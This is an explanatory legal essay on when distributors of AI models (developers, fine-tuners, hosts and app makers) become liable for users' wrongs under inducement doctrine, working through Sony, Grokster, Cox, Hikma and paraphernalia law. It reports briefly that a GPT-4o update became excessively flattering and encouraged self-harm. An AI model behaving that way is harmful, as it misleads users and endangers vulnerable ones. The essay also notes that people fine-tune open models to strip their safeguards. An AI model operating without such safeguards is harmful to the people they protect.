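# Inducement and marketing intent as a basis for liability when AI models are distributed

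## Who distributes an AI model, and when a user's wrong becomes the distributor's

Inducement is one ground on which a court can hold a supplier responsible for wrongs its customers commit with its product. A supplier induces when it provides the product with the aim that people use it unlawfully, and shows that aim by clear expression or other affirmative steps. In a case the US Supreme Court decided in 1911, the Kalem Company had filmed scenes from the novel *Ben Hur* without permission and sold the reels to dealers. The theatres that showed the film infringed the copyright. Kalem had not shown the film itself, and argued that it merely sold film, which has innocent uses. The Court held Kalem liable because it had "invoked by advertisement" the use that broke the law (quoted in Ochoa, 2026, *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*).

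Most of the law on the subject is still American. Courts have applied it to the Betamax video recorder, whose maker escaped liability in 1984, and to the file-sharing program Grokster, whose distributor did not in 2005. The question of a distributor's liability comes up again with AI models, because a model can pass through several parties before anyone uses it unlawfully. A distributor is anyone along the way who makes a model, a modified model or an app available to others, for money or free. Some distributors have no idea what the eventual user will do, while others built the product for the unlawful use.

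### From the developer to the user

The chain starts with a base model, a general-purpose model that a developer trains on a very large collection of text or images. Training produces a file of numbers, the model's weights. The developer can offer the model in two main ways. In a hosted service, the weights stay on the developer's servers, and customers send requests (prompts) over the internet and get answers back. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the file, and anyone can download it, run it on their own hardware and change it.

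Whether a developer hosts a model or releases its weights determines how much control it keeps. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that after launch, the operator of a hosted service can still check who its customers are, watch for misuse, enforce rules of use, and patch or withdraw the model. When outside evaluators found that an April 2025 update had made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It can't recall gpt-oss-120b this way, because that is an open-weight model, downloaded more than 3 million times a month from a single site. OpenAI could stop offering the file, but it has no reliable way to stop people using and sharing the copies they already have. Safety filters don't help much either, because anyone who has the weights can switch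 off a filter that came with them.

Publishers of open weights can still set terms through a licence, but those terms are often weak. Meta's licence for Llama 2 came with a list of prohibited uses, but Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation*, consider such prohibitions impossible to enforce once the weights are out. Many publishers don't try to restrict use. According to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), 61.4% of the top 500 models carry permissive open-source licences, and traditional licences of this kind cannot restrict what people use the product for. So a licence that doesn't forbid some abuse is weak evidence that the publisher wanted it.

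The next distributor is the fine-tuner, who trains an existing model further on chosen data for a narrower job. The research group LMSYS took Meta's Llama, trained it on conversations with ChatGPT that users had shared, and published the result as Vicuna, which others could then modify. A fine-tuner may distribute a whole model, like Vicuna, or only an add-on file, often called a LoRA, which adapts a base model to one subject or style and is useless without it. Hugging Face, the largest public site for models, hosts hundreds of thousands of LoRAs, according to *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (2026).

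These lineages can be long. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traces 146 derivatives of one IBM language model across five generations. Eighteen were made directly from IBM's model. Thirteen of those are just compressed copies, and all the later generations descend from two of the other five. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that 7% of downloads across Hugging Face go to models at least two rounds of modification away from the original.

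A fine-tuner does not take on the developer's purpose by receiving the model file, and the two can have quite different aims. The developer may train a model to refuse certain requests, and someone else may then train it to stop refusing. Casper and colleagues report thousands of open text models that people have tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Lee and colleagues conclude that courts may have to treat the two parties differently because they differ in knowledge, control and intentions.

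Hosts such as Hugging Face mostly carry models that other people made, giving each one a page where people can download it. A host can make a model harder to get by deleting its page or requiring people to request access, but copies already downloaded stay in circulation.

The app maker turns a model into something an ordinary person can use. It may run open weights on its own servers or pay a developer for access to a hosted model. In both cases it can add hidden instructions to the user's prompt and filter inputs and outputs, and it decides how to describe the product to the public. Stability AI offered its image model, Stable Diffusion, both through a web app called DreamStudio and as a download, so it had a good deal of control over people who used the app and almost none over those who downloaded the model.

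Advertisers and app stores bring customers to an app but don't supply the model. They can refuse or remove an app, and they may see more of its marketing than the developer of the base model does. The user, at the end of the chain, supplies the prompt and decides what to do with the output.

One company can hold several of these positions, and the lines between them are often blurry, as *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) points out. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes how no single participant in the chain sees all of it. European law deals with part of the problem by reassigning roles. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that under the EU AI Act, a party that substantially modifies a high-risk system counts as its provider. The rule depends on what the party did to the system, not on its motives.

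### Direct and secondary liability

Whoever commits a wrong is directly liable for it. Secondary liability is responsibility for a wrong that someone else, here usually the user, committed. It requires that the other person committed the wrong, although a copyright owner can sue the distributor without first suing the user. Some statutes make supplying a product an offence in itself, whether or not a user commits a wrong, so the distributor is directly liable.

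The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) describes the two forms of secondary liability in American copyright law. Vicarious liability falls on someone who profits directly from an infringement and has the right and ability to supervise the infringer, even if they don't know of the particular infringement. Courts have applied it to owners of entertainment venues for the music that performers played there. The other form is contributory infringement, which lower courts found for half a century where a party knew of an infringement and materially contributed to it. On that basis, they held an advertising agency liable for knowingly advertising infringing works.

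The Supreme Court rejected that test on March 25, 2026, in *Cox v. Sony*, a case about an internet provider whose subscribers pirated music. Contributory infringement now requires intent, which a copyright owner can prove only by showing that the supplier induced the infringement or that the service is tailored to infringement, meaning it has no substantial lawful use. Lee and colleagues wrote two years before the decision, so their conclusions about distributors who merely know of infringement no longer hold, but their account of who does what along the chain still holds.

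With AI it can be hard to say who the direct wrongdoer is. Suppose a user of a hosted image service types "elsa and anna from frozen" and gets a picture of Disney's characters. The user chose the infringement, and the service resembles a copy shop with a self-service machine. If the user types only "heroic princesses" and the same two characters appear, arguably the service infringed and the user did nothing wrong. If someone asks for a "frozen 3 screenplay" from a service whose operator has tuned it on film scripts to write sequels, the user and the operator may both be direct infringers. Lee and colleagues, who give these examples, say no single answer fits every system, and they count the operator's marketing among the relevant factors. They also raise the possibility that a court could decide the weights themselves contain copies of protected works, in which case publishing the weights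 would be direct infringement regardless of the distributor's purpose.

### The distributor's state of mind

Inducement depends on what the distributor wanted, and lawyers distinguish several grades of mental state. US federal law has no uniform definitions of them, so courts often borrow from the Model Penal Code, a model statute by the American Law Institute. Justice Elena Kagan paraphrased the code's definitions in a 2021 Supreme Court opinion, according to the ALI Adviser, the institute's publication. A person acts purposefully when they consciously desire a result, and knowingly when they are aware that the result is practically certain, whether or not they desire it. A person acts recklessly when they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk, in gross deviation from accepted standards. Negligence, the lowest grade, is failing to notice a risk that a reasonable person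 would have noticed.

The Congressional Research Service's *Mental States in Criminal Law* (2026) illustrates the four mental states with a glass in a rooftop restaurant after a baseball game. A patron who throws the glass at a rival fan in the street, hoping to hit him, acts with purpose. One who drops it on a crowd without wishing to hurt anybody, but almost certain that it will hit someone, acts with knowledge. A patron who leaves the glass on the ledge, aware that it could easily get knocked off, is reckless if it falls and hits a passer-by. A patron who never thought of the danger, but should have, is negligent. A few offences, typically ones involving explosives or toxic substances, carry strict liability, which applies regardless of state of mind.

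Civil law uses grades similar to these, and the minimum required for liability varies by field. Inducing patent infringement requires knowledge that the acts infringe, but willful blindness is also enough. A supplier is willfully blind if it believes infringement is highly probable and takes deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Trademark law can hold a supplier liable if it merely has "reason to know" that a customer is infringing, which sounds more like negligence to Ochoa.

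The most important distinction for a distributor is between purpose and knowledge. Someone who publishes an image model and recommends it for forging concert tickets has the purpose of helping forgers, while someone who publishes it for illustrators, practically certain that a few of a million downloaders will forge tickets, has only knowledge. The distinction isn't perfectly sharp. Two justices in *Cox*, who agreed with the result but not the reasoning, pointed to an old common-law principle that a court may infer intent when a person acts knowing that the consequences are substantially certain. Even they required knowledge about specific users, though, and a household's internet connection did not show who in the house was pirating music.

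### Capability, knowledge or purpose

The same model weights can serve lawful and unlawful ends. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) credits open release with letting outsiders scrutinise models, helping safety research, widening innovation and spreading power beyond a few countries and companies. According to Casper and colleagues, modified open-weight image models have also become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. A legislature or court that wants to act against unlawful uses without losing the benefits of open release has to decide whether to base a distributor's liability on what the model can do, what the distributor knew, or what the distributor intended.

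A capability rule is the easiest to apply, because nobody has to prove what the distributor knew or intended. But almost any general image or language model can do something unlawful, so the rule covers nearly everyone who publishes a model unless the forbidden capability is very narrow. A knowledge rule can be a compromise for hosted services, whose operators have accounts, logs and complaints and can cut off a particular customer. It works badly for open weights, because the publisher cannot see what each user does but can be practically certain that some user will do wrong. If that general knowledge is enough for liability, the rule covers nearly every publisher, as a capability rule does, and if the publisher must know about a specific user, the rule hardly ever applies.

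A purpose rule avoids both results. The maker of a general tool can publish it, improve it and even learn of abuses without becoming liable for them, while a seller who solicits wrongdoing cannot escape liability by pointing to the tool's lawful uses, which Kalem's film also had. The rule also suits a long supply chain, because a court can hold an app maker liable for what it advertised without holding liable a developer four links up that advertised nothing of the kind.

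The drawback is that distributors benefit from staying silent. Copyright owners sent Cox more than 163,000 notices about pirating subscribers over two years. In that time Cox cut off 32 subscribers for repeated infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills, yet it was not liable for contributory infringement. The two concurring justices objected that internet providers now face no realistic prospect of secondary copyright liability, whatever they know or do about infringement. Distributors of model weights can say even less. About a third of the 1.86 million models that Laufer and colleagues examined had no descriptive page, or model card. If a fine-tuner uploads a file under a bland name, fully aware of what its downloaders want it for, a court has little evidence of intent.

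The objection has partial answers. The seller of a product with no substantial lawful use can be liable without advertising it, vicarious liability requires no intent, and affirmative steps can include conduct as well as speech. A business also has to tell customers what it is selling, so apps that make fake nudes tend to advertise that they do. The objection is therefore strongest for free files that spread by word of mouth and much weaker for commercial apps.

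### The steps of the inquiry

Someone who has to judge a particular distributor can work in this order.

1. Establish the user's wrong: what the user did, which law it broke, and whether the user or a service did it directly. If a statute punishes the supply itself, look at what the distributor supplied.
2. Choose the legal test. Copyright, patent, trademark, criminal law and the newer AI statutes demand different states of mind, and some demand none.
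3. Gather the evidence of purpose, such as advertising, product names, descriptions, choice of training data, internal messages and sources of revenue.
4. Check the defences: free speech, Section 230 (the US statute that protects online services from liability for much of what their users post), and terms of use that forbid the misuse.
5. Decide, for that distributor alone, since two companies can offer identical weights and only one of them be liable.

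## Testing for inducement under copyright and patent law

The US Copyright Act has no rule on when one person is liable for another's infringement. The Supreme Court developed the rule in cases spanning a century, borrowing much of it from patent law. Most of what a distributor needs to know comes from three decisions, about a video recorder, a file-sharing program and an internet connection.

### Sony and the lawful uses of a product

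Universal and Disney sued Sony in 1976 over the Betamax, a home video recorder that could tape one channel while the owner watched another or was out. The studios sought damages from Sony and an injunction against making and marketing the machine, but nothing from the people who taped their films.

In the Supreme Court case *Sony Corporation of America v. Universal City Studios, Inc* (1984), Justice John Paul Stevens reviewed surveys that both sides had made of several hundred video recorder owners in 1978. Most owners mainly recorded programmes to watch once at a more convenient time and then erase, which is known as time-shifting. A substantial number had also built up libraries of tapes. Sports made up 7.3% of all recording, and the professional leagues testified that they had no objection. Adding religious and educational programmes whose owners also consented brings the share to about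 9%. Universal and Disney together owned well under 10% of what was on television. Nobody established how much of the recording was lawful overall, because the trial judge declined to make a finding.

An appeals court had held Sony liable, reasoning that people bought the machine to copy television and that virtually everything on television is under copyright. The Supreme Court reversed 5–4. Patent law has long protected sellers of "staple articles of commerce", ordinary goods that a buyer can use in many ways, even when some buyers use them to infringe a patent. Stevens extended that protection to copyright. He wrote that selling copying equipment is not contributory infringement if the equipment is merely "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". Time-shifting was such a use because many copyright owners allowed it and because the majority considered even unauthorized home time-shifting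 a fair use, meaning an unlicensed use that the Copyright Act permits.

About 9% of Betamax recording was lawful if one counts only recording with consent, but most of it was lawful if one adds fair use. Stevens declined to say how much lawful use is enough. Measuring the lawful share of an image model's output raises the same difficulty, because much of that output will also depend on fair use.

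Marketing played a small part in the case, and the justices disagreed about its significance. Sony had advertised the Betamax for recording "favorite shows" and "classic movies". Justice Harry Blackmun, dissenting, thought that these advertisements, with no visible warning about copyright, amounted to inducement if home taping infringed. He would have sent the case back for a finding on how much of the use was infringing. The majority relied on the trial judge's findings that Sony's only contact with buyers was at the moment of sale, and that there was no evidence its advertisements had influenced the copying in the case. The Court also mentioned a line in the instruction booklet warning owners that unauthorised recording might be against the law. According to Ochoa, the justices first voted 5–4 against Sony, and Sony won only because Justice Sandra Day O'Connor reconsidered.

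### Grokster and the evidence of purpose

Grokster and StreamCast gave away programs that let people copy files directly from one another's computers. An earlier service, Napster, had lost in court partly because it ran a central index of its users' music, which it could have policed. The newer programs had no central index, so their distributors couldn't see who was copying what. A statistician hired by the film and music companies that sued them found that nearly 90% of the files on one of the networks were copyrighted works. People had downloaded well over 100 million copies of the software. Grokster and StreamCast still won in the lower courts under *Sony*, because people could use the programs lawfully, to share Shakespeare or the recordings of bands that welcomed it, and the distributors didn't know of specific infringements when they could have acted on them.

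The Supreme Court unanimously set that ruling aside in 2005. Justice David Souter, writing for the Court, explained that *Sony* only stops courts from presuming bad intent from a product's design and sale, and that they may still use other evidence of intent. Under the inducement rule he then stated, a distributor is responsible for its users' infringement if it supplied the product because it wanted them to infringe, and if "clear expression or other affirmative steps taken to foster infringement" show that aim. Knowing about infringement isn't enough, and neither are a seller's ordinary acts, such as offering technical support or product updates.

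Souter picked out three features of the evidence. The most damaging was that the companies had targeted Napster's customers. StreamCast released a Napster-compatible program and advertised it to people using Napster-type software. One proposed advertisement asked where the users had gone "[w]hen the lights went off at Napster". A StreamCast executive described in an email a plan to capture Napster's 32 million users if a court shut the service down, and the company's chief technology officer wrote that the goal was to "get in trouble with the law and get sued", for the publicity. The evidence against Grokster was thinner. Grokster had put codes in its website so that people searching for "Napster" would land there and had sent out a newsletter promoting access to popular copyrighted music, and its name was apparently derived from Napster's.

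The second feature was that neither company tried to filter out copyrighted files. StreamCast even blocked the internet addresses of organisations that it suspected of monitoring its network. In footnote 12, though, the Court said that if a product has substantial lawful uses and there is no other evidence of intent, a court cannot find its distributor liable merely for failing to take steps to prevent infringement. A contrary rule would have removed much of the protection that distributors gained in Sony.

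The last piece of evidence was the companies' revenue. Users paid nothing, and the companies sold advertising on users' screens, so they earned more as use grew, and that use was overwhelmingly infringing. Souter wrote that this evidence alone would also not justify an inference of unlawful intent. Almost any business funded by advertising earns more when people use its product more.

The evidence did not have to be public. Nobody established whether StreamCast had ever released some of its advertisements, but the Court thought this didn't matter because such messages serve to prove the distributor's purpose from its own words. By the same reasoning, a fine-tuner's unpublished launch plan or private messages to a collaborator could count against it. Replies to support requests can also count. Both companies had answered emails from users who wanted help finding or playing copyrighted material,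 and the Court treated those replies as part of the inducing message, although ordinary technical support does not count against a distributor.

The justices disagreed about whether the software would have passed the *Sony* test without the evidence about marketing. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, joined by two others, thought the proof of lawful use was mostly anecdotal, and that even a large number of lawful copies could be insignificant beside the total. Justice Stephen Breyer, also joined by two others, noted that the plaintiffs' expert had classed 75% of the files as infringing and 15% as likely infringing, which left about 10%, close to the 9% in *Sony*. Breyer accepted that 10% might be too little without a plausible prospect of more lawful use. He gave television descramblers as an example of a product that fails, despite their theoretical lawful uses. The other three justices took no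 position, so the Court has never fixed the threshold. A general image model would pass on either view. An add-on file that only draws one studio's character is much more doubtful, though its publisher could point to parody and other fair uses.

The Supreme Court sent the case back without finding anybody liable. Grokster settled, and in 2006 the trial court ruled against StreamCast.

### How lower courts applied it: Lime Group and Fung

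In 2010 Kimba Wood, a federal judge in Manhattan, held Lime Group, the maker of another file-sharing program called LimeWire, liable for inducement without a trial. An expert's sample suggested that about 93% of the files on offer were copyrighted and not authorized for free distribution. Wood drew five factors from *Grokster*: the company's awareness of large-scale infringement, its efforts to attract infringing users, the help it gave them, its dependence on them for revenue, and its failure to do much about the infringement.

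Lime Group had bought Google advertisements that appeared when people searched for phrases such as "replacement napster". It left its filter off by default, although it blocked users from sharing songs bought from its own online shop. It also asked users to declare that they would not infringe, but this did not protect it from liability. Wood left open whether LimeWire had enough lawful uses to qualify for the protection of *Sony*, because a product's lawful uses are no defence to inducement.

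In 2013 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, extended the rule to Gary Fung, who distributed no software. He ran isoHunt and other websites that collected torrent files, small files that tell a user's computer where to find the pieces of a film or album. The court rejected Fung's argument that inducement covers only devices, because a person can foster infringement with a service as easily as with a device. It listed four elements of the claim: a product or service, infringement by users, the aim of promoting infringement, and causation.

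The evidence that Fung's object was to promote infringement came largely from his own conduct. One page of his website listed the 20 highest-grossing films then in American cinemas and invited users to upload torrents for them. Fung also personally answered forum posts from people who wanted to find particular films or burn them to disc.

To prove causation, the copyright owners had to show that people infringed by using Fung's service, but not that any of them had seen his encouragement. The judges were uneasy about how far this rule could reach, and warned that causation cannot be assumed where others offer an identical service. Their warning has some force for open models. If ten sites host the same weights and only one advertises the unlawful use, that site's operator can argue that a particular infringer got the file elsewhere.

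### Cox and the end of liability for knowledge

Lime Group and Fung sought out infringing users, whereas Cox Communications, an internet provider with about six million subscribers, only failed to remove them. The 163,148 notices Cox received came from MarkMonitor, a firm that Sony Music and other record companies had hired to trace illegal file-sharing to internet addresses with its software. Cox sent subscribers warnings, suspended some of them, and could end their service after 13 notices. It told the courts that this system had stopped 98% of the infringement identified. The record companies replied that Cox had cut off almost nobody for infringement, and cited employees who preferred to keep subscribers' payments rather than act on the notices.

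A jury found Cox liable for both contributory and vicarious infringement and awarded $1 billion, a little under $100,000 for each of 10,017 works. The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Virginia, reversed the finding of vicarious liability and ordered a new assessment of damages. It upheld the finding of contributory infringement because Cox had kept serving customers it knew would infringe.

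On March 25, 2026, the Supreme Court rejected that reasoning in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*, with Justice Clarence Thomas writing for seven justices. The decision left copyright owners two routes: showing that a provider induced infringement, or that its service was tailored to infringement. A provider induces infringement if it "actively encourages infringement through specific acts". Cox had discouraged infringement and had not promoted it, and internet access has many lawful uses.

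Thomas drew on the Court's older cases to conclude that knowing about infringement and failing to stop it do not, even together, amount to intent. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in the 1911 *Ben Hur* film case that a seller's indifferent knowledge of what a buyer plans to do does not make the seller responsible. Sony won its Betamax case even though it knew that some owners would infringe. Footnote 12 of *Grokster* ruled out liability for inaction alone.

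He wrote, however, that liability cannot rest *only* on knowledge and insufficient action. Both can presumably still support other evidence, as the missing filters did in *Grokster*. A plaintiff who has a distributor's advertisements can therefore also use the distributor's complaint logs and neglected safeguards, but these are not enough to establish liability without something like the advertisements.

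Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but objected to limiting secondary liability to two routes. She relied mainly on *Grokster*, in which the Court had said that *Sony* did not displace other theories of secondary liability and that courts could still use fault-based rules from the judge-made common law. One such rule is aiding and abetting, which makes a person liable for intentionally helping someone else commit a wrong. Sotomayor would have applied that rule and still ruled for Cox, because Cox did not know which users it was supposedly helping.

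She also argued that the majority had defeated the purpose of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which protects internet providers from secondary liability if, among other things, they have a reasonable policy of cutting off repeat infringers. A provider that faces no liability has no reason to qualify for that protection. She imagined a customer who tells a shop that he needs a new connection because a more scrupulous provider cut him off for years of piracy. Under the majority's rule, the shop can sell him one without risking liability.

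Thomas replied that Congress usually creates secondary liability expressly when it wants it, so the Court was "loath to expand" the copyright version beyond what its precedents had already recognised. He also replied that the 1998 act only creates defences, and provides that a company's failure to qualify for its protection must not count against the company's other defences. The second reply is a fair reading of the statute, but the first is incomplete because Thomas did not discuss the passage in *Grokster* that left open other grounds for secondary liability. Ochoa, who would have preferred Sotomayor's approach, adds that the formula the majority took from *Grokster* comes from Ginsburg's separate opinion, where she spoke for three justices and did not present the two routes as the only ones. Sotomayor's argument about precedent is stronger, but lower courts have to follow the majority.

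Ochoa's other criticism, which matters more for AI, is that Thomas treated a seller like Sony and a service provider alike. Sony never dealt with the buyer again after selling a machine, whereas a service provider has a continuing relationship with its customers and can end it. The operator of a hosted model is at least as well placed as Cox to stop an infringing customer, since it can often see the prompts as well as the account. Yet under a literal reading of *Cox*, the copyright owner has no contributory claim against an operator that learns one customer is using the model to make infringing copies and does nothing. The ruling does less for the publisher of open weights, who could not have stopped that customer anyway. The Congressional Research Service expects the ruling to make suits harder to win against AI companies and other firms whose tools some customers use to infringe.

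Copyright owners can still claim vicarious liability, which the Supreme Court did not review. The Fourth Circuit had rejected that claim against Cox because subscribers paid a flat monthly fee whatever they did online, and the record companies had no evidence that the chance to infringe attracted customers or made them pay more. Many AI apps also charge a flat fee, but if subscribers come for pictures of famous characters, the operator profits from the infringement more directly than Cox did, and it can close accounts. Ochoa predicts that copyright owners will now press both this theory and inducement, arguing that specific knowledge of infringing material shows intent. At least one court has already distinguished *Cox*, on grounds he considers tenuous.

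Trademark law may change as well. Its standard, knowledge or reason to know that a customer is infringing, dates from a 1982 Supreme Court decision. Apart from "reason to know," it is close to the rule the Court has now rejected for copyright. Until a court rules otherwise, a distributor whose model people use to forge brand logos should assume the older, stricter trademark standard applies.

### The patent statute and willful blindness

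The two routes in *Cox* correspond to two subsections of the Patent Act, 35 U.S.C. 271. Subsection (b) reads: "Whoever actively induces infringement of a patent shall be liable as an infringer." Subsection (c) covers someone who sells a material part of a patented invention, knowing that it is specially made to infringe the patent. It exempts staple articles suitable for substantial noninfringing use, and Stevens took his Betamax rule from this exemption.

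The patent rule on knowledge and willful blindness comes from the Court's 2011 decision in *Global-Tech v. SEB*. SEB had an American patent on a deep fryer. Pentalpha, a subsidiary of Global-Tech, bought one of SEB's fryers in Hong Kong, where it carried no American patent markings, and copied everything but its cosmetic features. Pentalpha then asked a lawyer whether its fryer infringed any patents, without mentioning the copying, and the lawyer missed SEB's patent. Pentalpha argued that it hadn't known about the patent. The Court agreed that ignoring a known risk is not enough for liability, but held that Pentalpha had been willfully blind. It reasoned that Pentalpha must have believed it very likely that such a successful product had an American patent, and that it deliberately avoided finding out by not telling the lawyer about the copying.

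Willful blindness can substitute for knowledge of the infringement, but a patent owner must still prove encouragement. A fine-tuner that avoids reading the comments on its own download page may be willfully blind to how people use the model, but it has not encouraged that use.

| Claim | What the distributor did | What it knew or wanted | Do substantial lawful uses defeat the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
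| Copyright, inducement | Supplied a product or service and took active steps to encourage infringement | Wanted people to use it to infringe | No |
| Copyright, tailored to infringement | Supplied something with no substantial lawful use | The court infers intent from the supply | Yes |
| Patent, 271(b) | Took active steps to encourage infringement | Knew that the acts infringed a patent, or was willfully blind to it | No |
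| Patent, 271(c) | Sold a material part of the invention, specially made to infringe | Knew of the patent and of the part's infringing use, or was willfully blind | Yes |

### Hikma and ambiguous statements

Few distributors explicitly tell their customers to break the law, so many cases will depend on ambiguous statements. The Supreme Court addressed such statements in *Hikma v. Amarin*, a drug patent case decided on June 4, 2026.

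Amarin sells the heart drug icosapent ethyl as Vascepa. American regulators approved it in 2012 for patients with severely raised levels of certain fats in the blood, and later for reducing the risk of heart attacks and strokes in a wider group. Amarin still held patents on the later use. When only some uses of a drug are patented, the law lets a generic manufacturer sell it with a "skinny label" that leaves out the patented uses. Hikma sold its generic with such a label. Amarin claimed that Hikma still encouraged doctors to prescribe the drug for the patented use, through the label's wording and through public statements that called the product a generic version of Vascepa and quoted sales figures for all of Vascepa's uses.

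The trial judge dismissed the claim, but the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, revived it. According to the Fed Circuit Blog (2026), the appeals court did not accept that siding with Amarin would gut the skinny-label system. Crouch (2026), in *Knowledge Isn't Enough*, called the March decision in *Cox* a troubling signal for Amarin's case.

The Supreme Court ruled unanimously for Hikma in an opinion by Justice Jackson. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) lists the Court's three elements of the claim: someone infringed the patent directly, the inducer knew that the acts infringed, and the inducer took active steps to encourage them. Only the active steps were in dispute. The Federal Circuit had asked how doctors might understand Hikma's statements. Jackson asked whether Hikma had actively encouraged infringement, "not merely how others may understand those statements", as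 quoted in Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Reinforces Pleading Standards For Active Inducement Of Patent Infringement* (2026). Lerner David's *Supreme Court Clarifies Induced Infringement Standard and Reinforces Skinny-Label Protection* (2026) reports that the Court required affirmative statements or actions, so omissions don't count.

The ruling helps defendants because it concerns what a plaintiff must put in its complaint. A plaintiff files its complaint before it can demand the other side's internal documents, and such documents were decisive against StreamCast. If a distributor's public statements are neutral, the copyright or patent owner may never get to see its internal emails. The Court did not raise the general standard for complaints, though. The American Intellectual Property Law Association's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Hikma Pharmaceuticals USA Inc. v. Amarin* (2026)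 describes that part of the decision as a reaffirmation of existing law, even though the association had urged the justices to rule the other way. Bloomberg Government's *High Court’s ‘Skinny Label’ Ruling Boosts Patent Case Defenses* (2026) predicts that technology companies will try to use the ruling too.

This is in slight tension with *Grokster*, where the Court did consider how an audience would understand a message. Souter thought a jury could find that Napster's users would take an offer of "the same services" to mean free copyrighted music. The two can be reconciled because nearly everyone knew what Napster was for, and StreamCast's own documents confirmed that it meant the message that way. Vascepa, by contrast, had a use that was no longer under patent, and a doctor who read that Hikma's drug was the generic version could not tell from that which use Hikma wanted. On this reading,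 a developer that calls its image model an open alternative to a commercial one has made a neutral statement. If it aims the same words at people whom a commercial service has just banned for copying cartoon characters, its conduct is much closer to StreamCast's.

### Britain and the European Union

British and European Union courts apply different tests from American ones. In *CBS Songs v. Amstrad* (1988) the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, considered a twin-cassette recorder that Amstrad had advertised for copying tapes, with a small-print warning that some copying needed permission. It found Amstrad not liable. Amstrad had not authorised infringement, because it gave buyers the power to copy without claiming to give them the right. Nor had it induced infringement, which in English law meant persuading an identifiable person to commit a particular infringement, and an advertisement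 to the general public does not do that. Grokster's advertisements might have survived that test, although British judges have since held the operators of file-sharing sites liable on stronger facts. EU law is stricter with platforms that know of infringement and do not act. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in cases involving YouTube and Cyando, which ran a file-hosting service called Uploaded, that a platform's operator itself infringes copyright if it does more than simply provide the platform. That includes knowingly promoting illegal sharing, which would also create liability in America, and supplying tools specifically intended for it. An operator also infringes if it learns of a specific illegal file and does not promptly remove it, or if it knows in general that users are posting illegal copies and does not install the safeguards expected of a reasonably diligent operator. A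 host that received as many precise notices as Cox did and left every file up would be liable under the European rule, while in America *Cox* would protect it from a claim of contributory infringement.

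## Testing whether a product is defined by its illegal use: drug paraphernalia, wiretap devices and lock-breaking tools

A copyright owner who sues a distributor for inducement has to show that some user infringed. Other American laws have no such requirement because they ban the product itself, so selling it is an offence even if the buyer never uses it. A court still has to decide whether the ban covers a particular product, which is difficult because most products have more than one use. Congress has written definitions based on illegal use for drug paraphernalia, eavesdropping devices and tools that get past digital locks.

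### Drug paraphernalia and the two pipe shops

Under 21 U.S.C. 863, anyone who sells, mails, imports or exports drug paraphernalia faces up to three years in prison. The term covers any product "primarily intended or designed for use" in making, hiding or taking an illegal drug. The statute lists fifteen examples, including water pipes, cocaine freebase kits and roach clips, which hold a cannabis cigarette that has become too short to hold by hand. It exempts items "traditionally intended for use with tobacco products" that are traded in the normal course of lawful business.

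For goods whose purpose is less obvious, the statute lists eight factors that a court may consider, along with anything else relevant. Suppose two shops sell the same small metal pipe, which burns tobacco and cannabis equally well.

| What a court may consider | Shop A, a tobacconist | Shop B, which caters to cannabis smokers |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions for use | The assistant explains how to pack tobacco | The assistant explains how to pack cannabis |
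| Descriptive material with the item | A leaflet shows pipe tobacco | The box shows a cannabis leaf |
| Advertising | A notice in a cigar magazine | A notice in a drug magazine |
| Display | Beside tins of tobacco | Beside roach clips and growing guides |
| Whether the seller is a legitimate supplier | Licensed tobacco dealer | No tobacco licence |
| Share of the shop's total sales | Small | Most of the takings come from such pipes |
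| Lawful uses in the community | Some local people smoke tobacco in them | The same |
| Expert testimony on use | Buyers here mostly smoke tobacco | Buyers here mostly smoke cannabis |

Of the eight matters the statute lists, only the lawful uses are the same in both shops. The statute doesn't rank them, but a seller can fake some more easily than others. A shopkeeper can rewrite a leaflet in an afternoon, but would have to run a different business to change the share of revenue that comes from such pipes. Prosecutors would have more trouble with a traditional briar pipe in either shop, because the tobacco exemption depends on the item's traditional use.

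### Hoffman Estates: design and marketing

Flipside, a shop in an Illinois village, sold records, jewellery, pipes and rolling papers. In 1978 the village began requiring a licence to sell any item "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs". The licence cost $150, and licensees had to record the name and address of everyone who bought such an item, for the police to inspect. Flipside sued before the village enforced the rule, arguing that it was too vague. The US Constitution requires laws to give ordinary people a fair chance to know what is forbidden and to limit arbitrary enforcement. An appeals court agreed with Flipside. It worried that the rule was unclear about ordinary pipes, and about paper clips sold next to *Rolling Stone* magazine.

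The Supreme Court reversed that ruling without dissent in *Village of Hoffman Estates v. The Flipside, Hoffman Estates, Inc* (1982). Justice Thurgood Marshall read "designed" as referring to the manufacturer's design, not the intent of the shop or its customers. The word covers at least items used mainly with illegal drugs because of their physical features, so it does not cover an ordinary pipe. He read "marketed" as referring to the retailer's deliberate display and promotion. Marshall called this second standard "transparently clear" and added that it requires intent, since a retailer can hardly market something for a use without intending that use. Flipside had displayed the magazine *High Times* and a book called *The Pleasures of Cocaine* near its pipes and coloured papers. A sign in the same part of the shop limited sales of "head supplies" to customers aged 18 or over, "head" being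 slang for a frequent drug user.

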